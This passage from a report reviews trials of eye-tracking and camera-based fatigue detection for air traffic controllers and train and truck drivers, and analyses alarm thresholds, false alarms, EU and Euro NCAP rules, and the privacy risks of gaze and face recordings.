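NLR has since used the same data to train machine-learning models that classify controllers' fatigue as high or low from blink duration, blink rate and three versions of PERCLOS. *Eye-tracking & AI*, a May 2025 presentation by Marsman and Bont, reports 92 percent accuracy, which looks hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.2.

How impressive 92 percent accuracy is depends on the cut-off for "high". The researchers tried two on the Karolinska scale, counting ratings as high if they were above 4 or if they were at least 7. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the campaign's average and spread, only about 12 percent would reach 7. A model that always predicted "low" would then be right about 88 percent of the time, so 92 percent would be a small improvement. The same accuracy would be impressive with the lower cut-off, because the two groups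 are closer in size.

The first discussion point Marsman and Bont raise is class imbalance, where one group is much larger than the other. This suggests that the high accuracy comes partly from the larger group being easy to classify. Their two cut-offs on the Samn-Perelli scale, "above 4" and "5 or more", are identical on a scale of whole numbers, so comparing them could not show whether the choice of cut-off mattered.

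Both count a rating of 5 as high fatigue, unlike the European survey, so the same controller could get different labels in two NLR projects. The researchers next plan to run an experiment with continuous eye tracking during 45-minute training sessions, which would provide new data for testing the models.

### Five minutes before and after a shift in China

A tracker loses fewer frames if the controller sits still. In August 2019, researchers at one of China's busiest control centres asked controllers to face a laptop for five minutes just before and just after their shift. To keep their eyes on the screen, the controllers played a simple game, pressing the space bar whenever a letter appeared. The laptop's camera took 24 pictures a second, and a neural network classified the eyes as open or at least 70 percent closed. *A Field Study of Work Type Influence on Air Traffic Controllers' Fatigue*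 (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analysed results from 67 men. Two others missed the second test.

The team had first improved its software and tried it on five volunteers. On average, the new software detected a face in 92 percent of frames, compared with 68 percent for the old method. These averages are calculated from the five volunteers' rows in the team's table. The table's own "average" row gives 93 and 65 percent, but it repeats the first volunteer's results. Even under favorable conditions, the new software missed the face in about one frame in 12.

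Thirty-two of the men worked in terminal control, which handles arrivals and departures, and 35 in area control, which mostly handles aircraft en route. PERCLOS was higher after work than before it in both groups, with a median rise of 7.2 percentage points in terminal control and 12.4 in area control. The rise varied a lot between shifts:

| Shift | Terminal control | Area control | Controllers tested |
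|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 12:00 | 7.2 points | 16.7 points | 14 |
| 12:00 to 18:00 | 7.3 points | 8.0 points | 23 |
| 18:00 to 24:00 | 24.9 points | 17.2 points | 21 |
| 0:00 to 8:00 | 1.0 point | 3.6 points | 9 |

The night shift produced the smallest rise in both groups, perhaps partly because terminal controllers already had higher PERCLOS when they arrived for it. Only nine people worked nights, so chance could also have played a large part. A system that scored fatigue as the change since the start of duty would have rated the night shift as the least tiring, which is almost certainly wrong.

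Some of the other figures are suspiciously large. A rise of 24.9 points means controllers had their eyes mostly shut for an extra 15 seconds of every minute while playing a game. They may have been exhausted, but the software may also have mistaken glances at the keyboard for closed eyes. The researchers collected no sleepiness ratings and did not use reaction times, so the study cannot settle this. They assumed that PERCLOS measures fatigue and used it to study shifts.

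The researchers' main conclusion, that the type of work affects fatigue, rests on a statistical mistake. They calculated the correlation between the terminal and area controllers' scores, found it weak and not significant, and concluded that the two groups differed significantly. But a weak correlation between two groups' scores does not show that the groups differ. The groups were also made up of different people, so there was no natural way to pair their scores, as a correlation requires. The increase within each group is better evidence because it comes from comparing each man with himself.

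Zhang and colleagues also consider any correlation below 0.3 very weak and the two variables basically unrelated. By that standard, none of the PERCLOS correlations in the European campaign would count as a relationship.

### Pupil size and gaze in live operations

In *Real-Time Assessment of Operator State in Air Traffic Controllers Using Ocular Metrics*, Kuo, Lenné and colleagues used computer vision to track the gaze and pupil size of eight controllers during 60-minute periods of live traffic. The controllers rated their fatigue on the Samn-Perelli scale and their workload on an adapted Bedford scale.

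Controllers who reported more fatigue had wider pupils, which is a little surprising because pupils usually shrink as people become sleepy. Pupils also widen with mental effort, so a tired controller's might have widened because they were working hard to keep up. They also respond strongly to light, which changes whenever someone looks from a dark radar display to a bright one. The trial covered only eight people for an hour at a time, so the result justifies a larger trial but not an alarm based on pupil size.

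Gaze spread, by contrast, narrowed as the controllers' ratings of their own workload rose. In the European campaign, Marsman and colleagues found no link between rated workload and blink rate or blink duration, the only eye measures they compared with it. Workload was also mostly low to moderate on their shifts, so there was little variation to detect.

Simulators avoid the second problem because researchers can increase the traffic. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues (2025) gave 18 controllers light, moderate and heavy tasks and predicted their workload from eye-tracking data. Such a model might eventually help a supervisor decide when to split a busy sector, but it would not necessarily detect fatigue, since a controller can be exhausted with nothing to do.

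### Face cameras in three towers

Towers are harder to film in than radar rooms because controllers look out of the window, down at flight strips and across at several instruments, and the daylight keeps changing. The Swedish provider LFV had this difficulty in a project described in *Final Report Safe Tower Baseline* (Meyer, 2021). The project aimed to record how controllers work in ordinary towers, for later comparison with remote towers, where controllers watch an airport on screens from another location.

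Twelve controllers took part at Tallinn and Tartu in Estonia and Kiruna in northern Sweden, across 20 shifts, only one of them at night. Two high-resolution cameras filmed each controller's face and upper body while a depth sensor tracked movement. The controllers also wore eye-tracking glasses for about 20 minutes around a take-off or landing, because longer use tires the eyes. They rated their workload every half hour.

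The software calculated the eye aspect ratio from the face video. The ratio was about 0.3 when a controller was fully awake, and a drop below 0.1 counted as a blink. The measurements could run for long periods without disturbing anyone, but they had gaps whenever a controller turned or moved to another instrument. Meyer concluded that monitoring requires several cameras.

Equipment trouble caused further data losses. The face cameras sometimes switched themselves off for reasons the team never identified, and the team ended up with about 70 percent of the planned face data. The team also lost the first four days of movement data because a depth sensor was damaged. The project still produced three times as much data as it had planned storage for. Each face camera filled 4 gigabytes in eight and a half minutes, or about 225 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift.

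By the end, the team had extracted blink data from 70 percent of the material but had run no statistical tests on it. They saw less body movement, longer fixations and more frequent blinking on the single night shift than during the day. Sleepiness would explain all three, but so might sparse traffic, darkness outside the window or the habits of whoever was on duty.

The workload ratings were little help as a reference measure because they stayed near the bottom of the scale, even in Tallinn, which has nearly 48,000 aircraft movements a year. The team eventually added a zero to the scale for periods with no work. A parallel project on lighting had given the same controllers a reaction-time test, and Meyer planned to compare the test results with the camera data. That would have been more informative, but the project ended before anyone did it.

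### Train drivers after an hour of memory work

The most recent trial studied train drivers. As trains become more automated, drivers spend more time supervising and less time driving, which makes their work more like that of a controller on a quiet night. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center and six others on a real train, on a track closed to other traffic.

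Each driver drove for 15 minutes, did a tiring memory task for an hour and then drove for another 15 minutes. In the memory task, the driver listened to a series of three-digit numbers and typed either the latest number or the one that came one, two or three places before it. Sensors recorded the drivers' heartbeat, breathing, brain waves and skin conductance. Glasses with built-in cameras recorded their blinks, so the trial tested blink duration as a sign of fatigue, but not whether a dashboard camera could measure it.

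In the table, the three physical measures show how far the average reading lay from each driver's own average, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Simulator, first and second drive | Real train, first and second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating (1–9) | 3.21, 5.50 | 2.17, 3.33 |
| Heart rate variability | −0.35, 0.32 | −0.31, 0.32 |
| Breathing rate | 0.09, −0.08 | 0.13, −0.11 |
| Blink duration | −0.44, −0.44 | −0.70, −0.70 |

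Heart rate variability rose and breathing slowed in both settings, as the researchers had expected, but blink duration did not change. The researchers recommend heart rate variability and breathing as the best starting point for monitoring drivers.

That recommendation goes further than the data. None of the statistical tests reached significance. No comparison group spent the hour resting, so the drivers' heartbeat and breathing may have settled simply because they got used to the experiment. The blink result is weaker still because usable data came from only nine of the 14 simulator drivers and three of the six on the train. Vibration disconnected sensors on the real train, and several wireless devices running together overloaded the connection.

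During both drives, blinks were shorter on average than the drivers' own averages for the whole recording, so they must have been longer at some other point, presumably during the memory task, when the drivers had little to look at. Bosch and colleagues suggest that watching the track kept the blinks short despite the fatigue. If so, a controller concentrating on a radar display might also blink normally for some time after becoming tired.

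### Whether the kind of fatigue explains the difference

Bosch and colleagues offer another explanation for the unchanged blinks. Psychologists distinguish active fatigue, which comes from sustained effort, from passive fatigue, which comes from long, monotonous watching. An hour of memory work causes active fatigue, while supervising an automated train mostly causes the passive kind. Drooping eyelids and long blinks are signs of approaching sleep, so they could plausibly respond to monotony and lost sleep but not to an hour of hard thinking.

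The European campaign supports this less than it first seems to. Its controllers worked mostly at night with a light to moderate workload, so they should have had both sleepiness and passive fatigue, and their eye closure, measured as PERCLOS, did rise somewhat with their ratings. But their blink duration was no more useful than the train drivers'. Bosch and colleagues did not calculate PERCLOS, though they acknowledge that a composite measure might have been more sensitive.

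The drivers also reported some sleepiness. Their average rating in the simulator rose to 5.50, the same as the controllers' at the end of their shifts, and the drivers' rating had risen by more. If the two groups' eyelids did differ so much, an account based only on the kind of fatigue would have to explain why they differed when the average sleepiness ratings were the same.

The choice of eye measure therefore explains the results at least as well as the type of fatigue does, and the small samples alone may explain them. A better experiment would have the same people do an hour of demanding work on one day and an hour of uneventful monitoring on another, with a rested day for comparison, and record blinks, PERCLOS and heartbeat each time.

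### Still at the trial stage

None of these trials has led to a camera system that control rooms routinely use to detect fatigue. The UK air traffic control provider NATS has its own eye-tracking team, and its *Eyes in the sky* (2024) describes how gaze data can reveal busy spots in the airspace, awkward software and weaknesses in a trainee's scanning. It presents fatigue monitoring only as a possibility, suggesting that controllers' pupil size might provide "an early indication of when they will need a rest".

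LFV returned to simpler methods for its next field project on fatigue, described in *COLA I Final Research Report* (Peukert, 2023). After workshops with fatigue experts and experienced operational staff, it chose a one-question sleepiness scale and a reaction-time test, repeated over three-week periods. The project needed methods that were simple and efficient enough for live operations, and LFV's tower cameras had not been.

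China may be closest to routine use of camera monitoring, but it presented its system to ICAO without results, and the Chinese field study filmed controllers only before and after work.

There seem to be no comparable published trials with rail dispatchers or operators in power and nuclear control rooms. Results from radar controllers may not carry over to them. An operator who gets up to check a wall of instruments leaves the camera's view, and one who waits hours for an alarm may tire differently from a controller who talks to pilots all night.

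### Felt tiredness and operational errors

The trials provide modest evidence that controllers' eyes are closed more when they feel more tired. None tested whether eye closure predicts mistakes, though predicting mistakes is the main reason a control room would want a camera.

Ratings of tiredness are a poor proxy for performance. In the European campaign, neither fatigue nor sleepiness ratings correlated with reaction times, and Marsman and colleagues report no direct comparison between reaction times and eye closure. The train drivers felt sleepier on their second drive but reacted faster to targets beside the track, probably because they had practised. A detector that perfectly reproduced their sleepiness ratings would have wrongly suggested that their performance had declined.

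Only the tower project happened to record a safety-relevant event. At Kiruna on 21 January 2020, a car and an aircraft came into conflict on the runway after a misunderstanding between the tower and the car's driver. A student controller, supervised by an instructor, gave the driver an instruction and then, about 20 seconds before the event, started a phone call about a departing flight without waiting for the driver to repeat the instruction back. This readback is compulsory because it exposes misunderstandings, but neither the student nor the instructor noticed that it was missing.

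The eye-tracking data showed the student looking down at the flight strip throughout the call. The instructor also looked down most of the time, glancing outside for no more than five seconds at a time. Meyer suggests that the student became absorbed in the call, though only interviews could confirm it. Both people were awake and busy, so a drowsiness score would probably have shown nothing unusual. Gaze data helped explain the event afterwards, but software would have had to detect the missing readback in the radio traffic to prevent it.

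Serious events are too rare to test a detector against. If one duty in 1,000 contained a reportable error, researchers would have to repeat a 20-person trial about 50 times to expect one. They could instead pool data from many shifts. *The Analysis of Occurrences Associated with Air Traffic Volume* (Li, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) examined the alertness of 57 European controllers alongside traffic volume and recorded safety events. A provider could add camera scores to a study of this kind.

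Trials could test camera scores sooner by counting small lapses, such as missed readbacks, slow replies to pilots and late handovers. These are common enough to count, and radio recordings and system logs already contain much of the evidence. If such lapses became more frequent in the minutes after a camera score rose, even when traffic and time of night were the same, the score would be useful whether or not the controller felt tired.

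## From score to alarm: thresholds, false alarms and the response

A fatigue score triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold that the provider or manufacturer must choose. A low threshold catches more of the tired controllers but also interrupts more of the alert ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. No threshold avoids both errors while the scores of tired and alert people overlap. The overlap was large in the European eye-tracking campaign, where eye closure was only weakly related to rated fatigue.

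### Moving the threshold

The middle row of this table shows the results for the earlier example of 1,000 duties, 5.6 percent of them with critical fatigue, and an invented detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. The other rows show how the same detector would perform at different thresholds if tired and alert controllers' scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Fatigued duties found | Fatigued duties missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
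|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53 | 3 | 283 | 16% |
| Middle | 45 | 11 | 94 | 32% |
| High | 23 | 33 | 9 | 72% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 22 more tired controllers but adds 85 false alarms, about four for each extra controller found. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds only eight more and adds 189 false alarms, about 24 for each. A provider with spare staff might accept four unnecessary breaks to find one controller who needs relief, but probably not 24.

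These figures assume one classification per duty, but a camera system that scores every minute has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose an alert controller spends 360 minutes on position and the system has a per-minute specificity of 99 percent. It will wrongly flag 1 percent of those minutes, an average of 3.6 false alarms per duty. If the errors are independent, 97 percent of duties will have at least one false alarm. A room with 20 such controllers would average 72 false alarms per shift. Reducing the rate to one false alarm per controller every ten duties would require a per-minute specificity of 99.97 percent.

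### Waiting for a sustained signal

Systems usually reduce false alarms by waiting until the signal has lasted for some time. If a system requires three flagged minutes in a row and its errors are random, an alert controller would get a false alarm about once in 2,800 duties.

Real errors come in runs, because glare on glasses or a long look at the desk can spoil several minutes in a row. Suppose that after one false minute there is a 50 percent chance that the next is false too. The 3.6 false minutes then form about 1.8 runs per duty, and a quarter of these runs last at least three minutes. That makes 0.45 false alarms per duty, or roughly one every two duties, which is well below 3.6 but still far above the rate for random errors.

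Waiting for three drowsy minutes in a row also delays the warning by at least two minutes, in which an airliner at 800 km/h covers about 27 km. One missed minute restarts the count. If the software detects 80 percent of truly drowsy minutes, independently of each other, it has a 72 percent chance of finding three in a row within five such minutes. Requiring any three of the last five minutes raises this chance to 94 percent but produces more false alarms.

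A controller who has fallen asleep needs a separate, much faster alarm. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which sets out how the European car-safety programme scores driver monitoring, counts an eye closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep. To earn points, the car must warn the driver immediately, and the warning must seem more urgent than one for distraction or ordinary drowsiness.

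A fast alarm must make very few errors. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) gives manufacturers indicative values, not pass marks. The last column applies them to six hours at a console.

| Condition | Share of cases detected | False alerts per hour | False alerts at six hours per duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 | 3 per duty |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 1 in 17 duties |
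| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 1 in 33 duties |

A manufacturer would struggle to prove the lowest indicative rate, 0.005 false sleep alerts an hour. The guidance suggests testing over about 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and the same at night. Even at the upper end, 200 hours in total without a false sleep alert would be compatible with a true rate of 0.015 an hour, three times the indicative value. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.005 would take about 600 hours without a false alert.

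### What the EU accepts in cars

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the EU's drowsiness rule for vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. It requires the system to analyse how the person drives, for example from steering or lane position, but a camera is optional. TRL notes that many cars rely mainly on steering, often combined with journey time and time of day. The rule is therefore a benchmark for how well a warning must work, whatever sensor the system uses.

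The system must warn at level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may warn at level 7. The manufacturer tests it in a simulator or on the road, with at least ten people who had no part in developing it. The participants rate their sleepiness about every five minutes once they reach level 6. Each participant must contribute at least one correct warning or one miss.

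The manufacturer calculates the sensitivity for each person and then averages them. To pass, either the average must exceed 40 percent or an estimated 95 percent of participants must have a sensitivity above 20 percent. For tests on an open road, the limits drop to 35 and 17.5 percent. The smallest permitted simulator test has ten people with one drowsy episode each, and a system that warned five of them would pass. That result is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 19 to 81 percent.

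The scoring is also lenient at level 7. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is at least 7, but failing to warn counts as a miss only once the driver has reached 8.

The rule sets no minimum specificity, meaning no numerical limit on false alarms. A device that beeped every five minutes would score 100 percent if judged only by the pass mark. It should fail on other requirements, since manufacturers must also minimise errors and an approval body reviews the evidence. The European Commission justified the modest requirements by citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and the difficulty of inferring drowsiness indirectly.

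Other countries are adopting the same approach. In March 2026, all 35 parties present at the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for a drowsiness-warning regulation based on the EU one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). A working group is already drafting a revised version and wants until October 2028 to finish it (GlobalAutoRegs, *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG*).

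At 40 percent sensitivity, a control-room system would detect about 22 of the 56 critically fatigued duties and miss about 34. Its vendor could truthfully advertise it as meeting the EU requirement for cars. TRL's *Review of Driver State Monitoring Technologies* found no evaluation standards for equipment that fleets add to existing vehicles, which is closer to what a control room would buy.

### An alarm for the controller alone

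The simplest arrangement, and probably the easiest to accept, is to warn only the controller. *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (2020), a study for Australia's truck regulator, the NHVR, found that most drivers preferred alerts for unsafe events to continuous surveillance.

The EU car rule allows alarm sounds of 50 to 90 decibels. At the upper end, everyone in a radar room would hear the alarm, and a pilot might too if the controller's microphone was open. A vibrating seat or a tone in the headset would be more discreet. The system should also notify the controller when it has stopped working. Euro NCAP expects a car to inform the driver within ten seconds if a hat or very dark sunglasses have disabled the monitoring. Without such a notice, a controller whose camera was blocked could take the lack of alarms as a good result.

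A private alarm can wake a controller or prompt them to stand up, but they are still in charge of the traffic. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) describes real-time feedback as something that can help drivers decide to take a break. A truck driver can stop at the next rest area, but a controller has to stay until a colleague takes over the traffic.

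### An alarm for the supervisor

A supervisor can bring a break forward or send a relief controller. If the fatigue comes from heavy traffic, the supervisor can also split the sector between two people. Splitting works poorly for drowsiness on a quiet night, because it uses a second controller and leaves both with even less to do. Merging the sector with a neighbouring one would make more sense then, if the colleague who takes it over is alert and qualified for that airspace.

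The best short-term remedy for sleepiness is sleep. EASA's contractors recommend naps during breaks "where appropriate". A nap takes longer than an ordinary break because the controller needs time to recover from sleep inertia before taking traffic again.

Responding to an alarm takes staff time, even when the alarm is false. In a room of 20 controllers, the middle threshold in the first table would produce about three alarms per shift, two of them false. If another controller took over for half an hour after each alarm, the provider would need about an hour and a half of spare controller time per shift. That may be manageable by day, but not when a controller works alone at night, as at Brisbane.

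If no relief is available, a supervisor can ask a colleague to listen in, reduce the flow of traffic into the sector, transfer it to another unit or call someone in from home. Any of these could take longer than the controller can stay awake, so the provider should decide the order of these steps before it switches the cameras on. If the supervisor can only tell the controller to carry on, the alarm does little more than create a record that managers knew about the controller's condition.

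Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, gives credit to cars that start collision warnings or automatic braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a driver the monitoring system classifies as impaired than for an attentive one. Software that warns controllers of converging aircraft could likewise alert a tired controller sooner, although earlier warnings would also produce more false alarms.

### Scores for the roster

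The slowest route is to send the scores to whoever plans the shifts. China's proposal to ICAO envisages this. Planners can learn something from a detector that is too unreliable to judge an individual, because they can estimate its errors and correct for them over many duties:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Suppose the detector with 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false alarm rate flags 24 percent of night duties. The estimated true rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20 percent. With 400 independent night duties, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. A planner could see that nights were a problem without knowing which flagged controllers had been tired.

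The correction fails if the detector's error rates are different at night. If dim light raised the false alarm rate to 15 percent, the same 24 percent flag rate would mean a true rate of only 14 percent. Unequal error rates between groups of people would distort comparisons between teams in the same way.

Roster changes can also reduce sleep debt. In the European survey, each additional 10 percent of sleep debt raised the risk of critical fatigue by 80 percent.

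A short recording may miss how fatigue developed, even when it is used to investigate a single event. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR and Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) recording duration* summarises a road study in which 17 of 24 professional truck drivers reached level 8 at night, after 56 minutes on average. The summary concludes that a ten-minute record would miss relevant information and that up to an hour could be useful. Longer recordings of controllers would also mean more hours of sensitive data.

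### The Australian truck trial

The best-known evidence that alarms have any effect comes from trucking. In December 2025, Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* was still promoting the manufacturer's monitoring system with a trial that Fitzharris and colleagues published in 2017.

The trial used records from one Australian freight company between 2011 and 2015, covering 342 trucks and about 1.1 million hours. In the first period, the cameras recorded without warning drivers. In the second, the system warned them with a sound and a vibrating seat. In the third, the manufacturer's staff also called the company, whose dispatchers could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. In all three periods, an analyst checked a three-second video of each event and counted it only if the driver's eyes had been closed for at least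 1.5 seconds.

| Period | Trips with a fatigue event | Events per 1,000 hours of driving | Adjusted change from the silent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent recording | 3.74% | 56 | |
| Alarm to driver | 1.3% | 17.9 | −66% |
| Alarm to driver and call to company | 0.18% | 1.3 | −94% |

The adjusted figures account for driving time and repeated trips by the same truck. The reductions were similar, at 69 and 97 percent, in the 16 trucks that ran in all three periods.

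These are very large effects. The share of trips with at least one event fell by about 65 percent when the alarms began, even though an alarm sounds only after the camera has detected an event and so cannot prevent the first one of a trip. Waking drivers up therefore cannot be the main explanation. Drivers may have slept more or stopped sooner because they knew that the system would react. Something else at the company may also have changed.

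The trial cannot separate these explanations, because it had no comparison group whose cameras stayed silent while the others got alarms. The company already had a strong safety programme and introduced new information on fatigue and health around the start of the silent period. The researchers did not know who was driving or what dispatchers did after a call. They counted eye closures detected by the camera and had no data on crashes or near misses, so a driver who learned to keep the camera from detecting closed eyes would have been recorded as an improvement.

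Seeing Machines paid for the research, and one of the four researchers, Lenné, had become its chief scientific officer in 2014. Lenné and Fitzharris had earlier studied the same manufacturer's technology in 49 trucks at three South African companies over five months. Their paper, *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (2016), reported a 93 percent reduction in fatigue events. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but an independent team has more reason to look for other explanations.

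Newer evidence has not filled the gap. In its 2020 research, the Australian regulator described evaluation as still at an early stage. The later road study of 24 drivers examined how drowsiness develops and did not test whether a warning improves safety. There is no comparable trial of alarms for controllers. A provider could run one by first recording every team with the alarms off, then switching them on team by team in random order. It would count missed readbacks and late handovers as well as eye closures.

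The human check is worth copying, at least in principle. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90 percent of real alarms and rejects 80 percent of false ones. Of the 139 alarms at the middle threshold, the supervisor would receive about 41 real and 19 false ones, raising the share of correct alarms from 32 to 68 percent. But somebody would be watching videos of controllers' faces, and three seconds of video may not be enough to tell a sleepy controller from one reading a flight strip.

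### Distraction, disbelief and false reassurance

An alarm could interrupt a controller in the middle of an instruction to a pilot. The software can hold a warning about gradual fatigue until the radio is quiet, since a minute's delay matters little after an hour of increasing drowsiness. A sleep alarm has to sound immediately, but a correct one interrupts no work because the controller is asleep. The main danger is a false sleep alarm in heavy traffic, so the rate of false sleep alarms should be very low. The truck trial did not measure whether its alarms distracted anyone.

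People may also stop believing the alarms. If only 32 percent are correct, a controller who dismisses every one will be right about two times out of three. The EU rule lets drivers mute drowsiness warnings until they next start the car, while Euro NCAP does not let them adjust the detection sensitivity. Locking the settings keeps the alarm on but doesn't make people trust it. Giving the reason for an alarm, such as "eyes closed for two seconds", would at least let the controller judge whether it was plausible.

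The truck drivers heard false alarms too, because the system warned them before the analyst had checked the video. Recorded events still fell by two-thirds, which suggests that some false alarms are tolerable. This is weaker evidence for a radar room, where a controller might get several false alarms in one shift. Events fell further after the company began to receive calls, which suggests that an alarm works better when somebody follows it up.

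False reassurance is the objection that should worry fatigue specialists most. A tired controller may keep working because the alarm has not sounded, or a manager may use the cameras to justify longer sessions. With 40 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that a controller is critically fatigued only from 5.6 to 3.8 percent. With 80 percent sensitivity and the same specificity, the chance falls to 1.3 percent, but the system still misses 11 critically fatigued controllers in 1,000 duties.

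In the truck trial, first events came later in the trip once the alarms were on, which is some evidence that drivers did not rely on the alarm to push themselves further. But the researchers could not rule out such reliance because they had no data on the drivers' sleep and breaks. Providers can guard against it by leaving duty limits and break times unchanged, so that nobody works an extra hour because a camera raised no alarm.

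## What the recordings reveal beyond tiredness, and who may use them

The data behind a few-second alarm can last for years. Each record, from the video to the alarm log, contains more about the controller than how tired they are.

| Record | What it can disclose |
|---|---|
| Face video | Identity, approximate age, visible illness, which colleagues sat nearby and what they were doing |
| Points on the face | Posture, yawning, talking, time away from the desk |
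| Gaze trace | Which screens and aircraft the controller looked at, scanning habits, possibly identity |
| Calibration file | Measurements of the eyes that differ between people |
| Fatigue scores | Patterns of poor sleep over weeks or months |
| Alarm log | Who triggered each alarm, when, and what the supervisor did about it |

Video is the most open-ended record because anyone who keeps it can analyse it again with newer software. A provider that stored colour video to study eyelids could now use it to make a rough estimate of heart rate.

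### Recognising a person by their gaze

A provider already knows from the roster who was on duty. Identification from eye movements matters more when the provider shares data with others, for example when it gives a researcher or manufacturer gaze recordings with the names removed.

Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, used eye-movement recordings from 9,202 people who followed a jumping dot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. They trained a neural network on recordings from 6,747 of these people and tested it on the other 2,455. The network converted 20 seconds of eye movement into 128 numbers, and the software treated two recordings as coming from the same person if their numbers were similar enough. At a setting that accepts the wrong person once in 50,000 attempts, the best version rejected the right person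 2.4 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on which data the software has. The headset estimated both the line of sight and the axis of the eyeball, using each person's calibration for the angle between them. The table shows versions of the network that had less training than the best version. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the software is as likely to reject the right person as to accept the wrong one.

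| Gaze data used | Equal error rate | Right person rejected at the 1-in-50,000 setting |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, one eye | 8.53% | 99.2% |
| Line of sight, both eyes | 3.73% | 93.1% |
| Line of sight and eyeball axis, both eyes | 0.08% | 17.7% |
| Only the difference between the two axes, both eyes | 0.27% | 45.6% |

The last row suggests that calibration data alone can identify someone quite well. If both of a person's recordings used the same calibration, the network may partly have recognised the stored settings instead of the eyes. But a control room that reused a controller's calibration would create the same link between shifts, so deleting the names from such a file would not make it anonymous.

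Lohr and colleagues estimate that their software would do no better than chance at picking one person out of about 148,000. A radar room has far fewer people. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, even the one-eye version would pick the right person out of 20 about 79 percent of the time. A console camera would probably do worse because it measures gaze from further away than a headset does.

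Matching people across devices is much harder. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics*, tried it with 21 people and three eye trackers. Using recordings of up to a minute of reading, their software matched 15 percent of people, or about three, between a laboratory tracker and a headset. The rate expected by chance was 4.8 percent, and chance alone would produce such a result roughly one time in 13. The software could not identify people at all with the third tracker. This is weak evidence that anyone could link eye recordings from a controller's console to those from their car, although software trained on several devices might do better.

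### Alcohol and low blood sugar

Alcohol makes the eyes' jumps slower and smaller and the fixations between them longer, so driver-monitoring cameras can pick up some signs of drinking. Deuber, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Moving Beyond the Simulator* (2025) with 54 people in a real car on a test track, 31 of them in the group that drank. They report the AUROC, the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen sample recorded after drinking higher than a randomly chosen sober one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

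Keshtkaran, von Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Blood Alcohol Level Through Facial Features for Driver Impairment*, used ordinary colour video of faces. Sixty volunteers drove an indoor simulator sober, slightly drunk and severely drunk, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Develop In-Car Camera That Can Spot a Drunk Driver* (2024). Stent, Gideon and colleagues, in *Beyond Breathalyzers*, designed four short tests drivers could take before setting off. Lehmann, Zueger and colleagues (2024) looked for low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes as they drove a real car.

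| What the software inferred | Study | People | Result from face, gaze or head data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alcohol | Deuber and colleagues | 54 | AUROC 0.79 |
| Blood alcohol above 0.05 g/dL | Deuber and colleagues | 54 | AUROC 0.75 |
| Blood alcohol from 0.05 g/dL | Keshtkaran and colleagues | 60 | 75% accuracy |
| Blood alcohol near 0.10 g/dL | Stent and colleagues | 50 | 67% balanced accuracy in the best test |
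| Low blood sugar | Lehmann and colleagues | 30 | AUROC 0.70 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of drunk people classified correctly and the share of sober people classified correctly. In the best of Stent's tests, people also pressed buttons in response to lights. Accuracy in the other three tests was close to chance.

None of these results would justify accusing anyone. When Deuber's team added data from the car's controls, their system detected more drinking but still flagged 28 percent of sober samples. At that error rate, if a controller had been drinking on one of 1,000 duties, the system would wrongly flag about 280 of the others. Drinking can also look like sleepiness, since both can lengthen blinks. When Deuber and colleagues included people who had not drunk, to check for drowsiness and practice effects, the combined system's AUROC for detecting any alcohol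 fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

The research nevertheless shows how a fatigue camera could also be used to check sobriety. Stent and colleagues suggest using their tests to monitor employees in industries where sobriety is critical to safety. Their software compares a new recording with one of the same person sober, and a provider that stored a baseline of each controller when alert, for fatigue detection, would already have a similar reference.

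### Inferences that remain conjecture

*Automatic Gaze Analysis* (2021) lists ethnicity, personality, skills and mental health among the things gaze data may reveal. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) cites research connecting eye movements with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases. *Privacy Implications of Eye Tracking in Mixed Reality* (2020) lists other traits that eye tracking could reveal, including anxiety, depression, autism and sexual orientation, and calls for more research.

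Many of these inferences require particular images. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) describes estimates of body mass index from how people looked at images of food, and of gender from how they looked at faces. Identification, however, can work without knowing what the person saw. *EyeSpy* (2026) argues that findings from ordinary screens carry over to headsets because the same processes of attention guide the eyes in both. The findings may carry over less well to a radar display, which shows neither food nor faces and where the traffic largely determines where a controller looks, so it is conjecture that recordings would reveal such traits in controllers.

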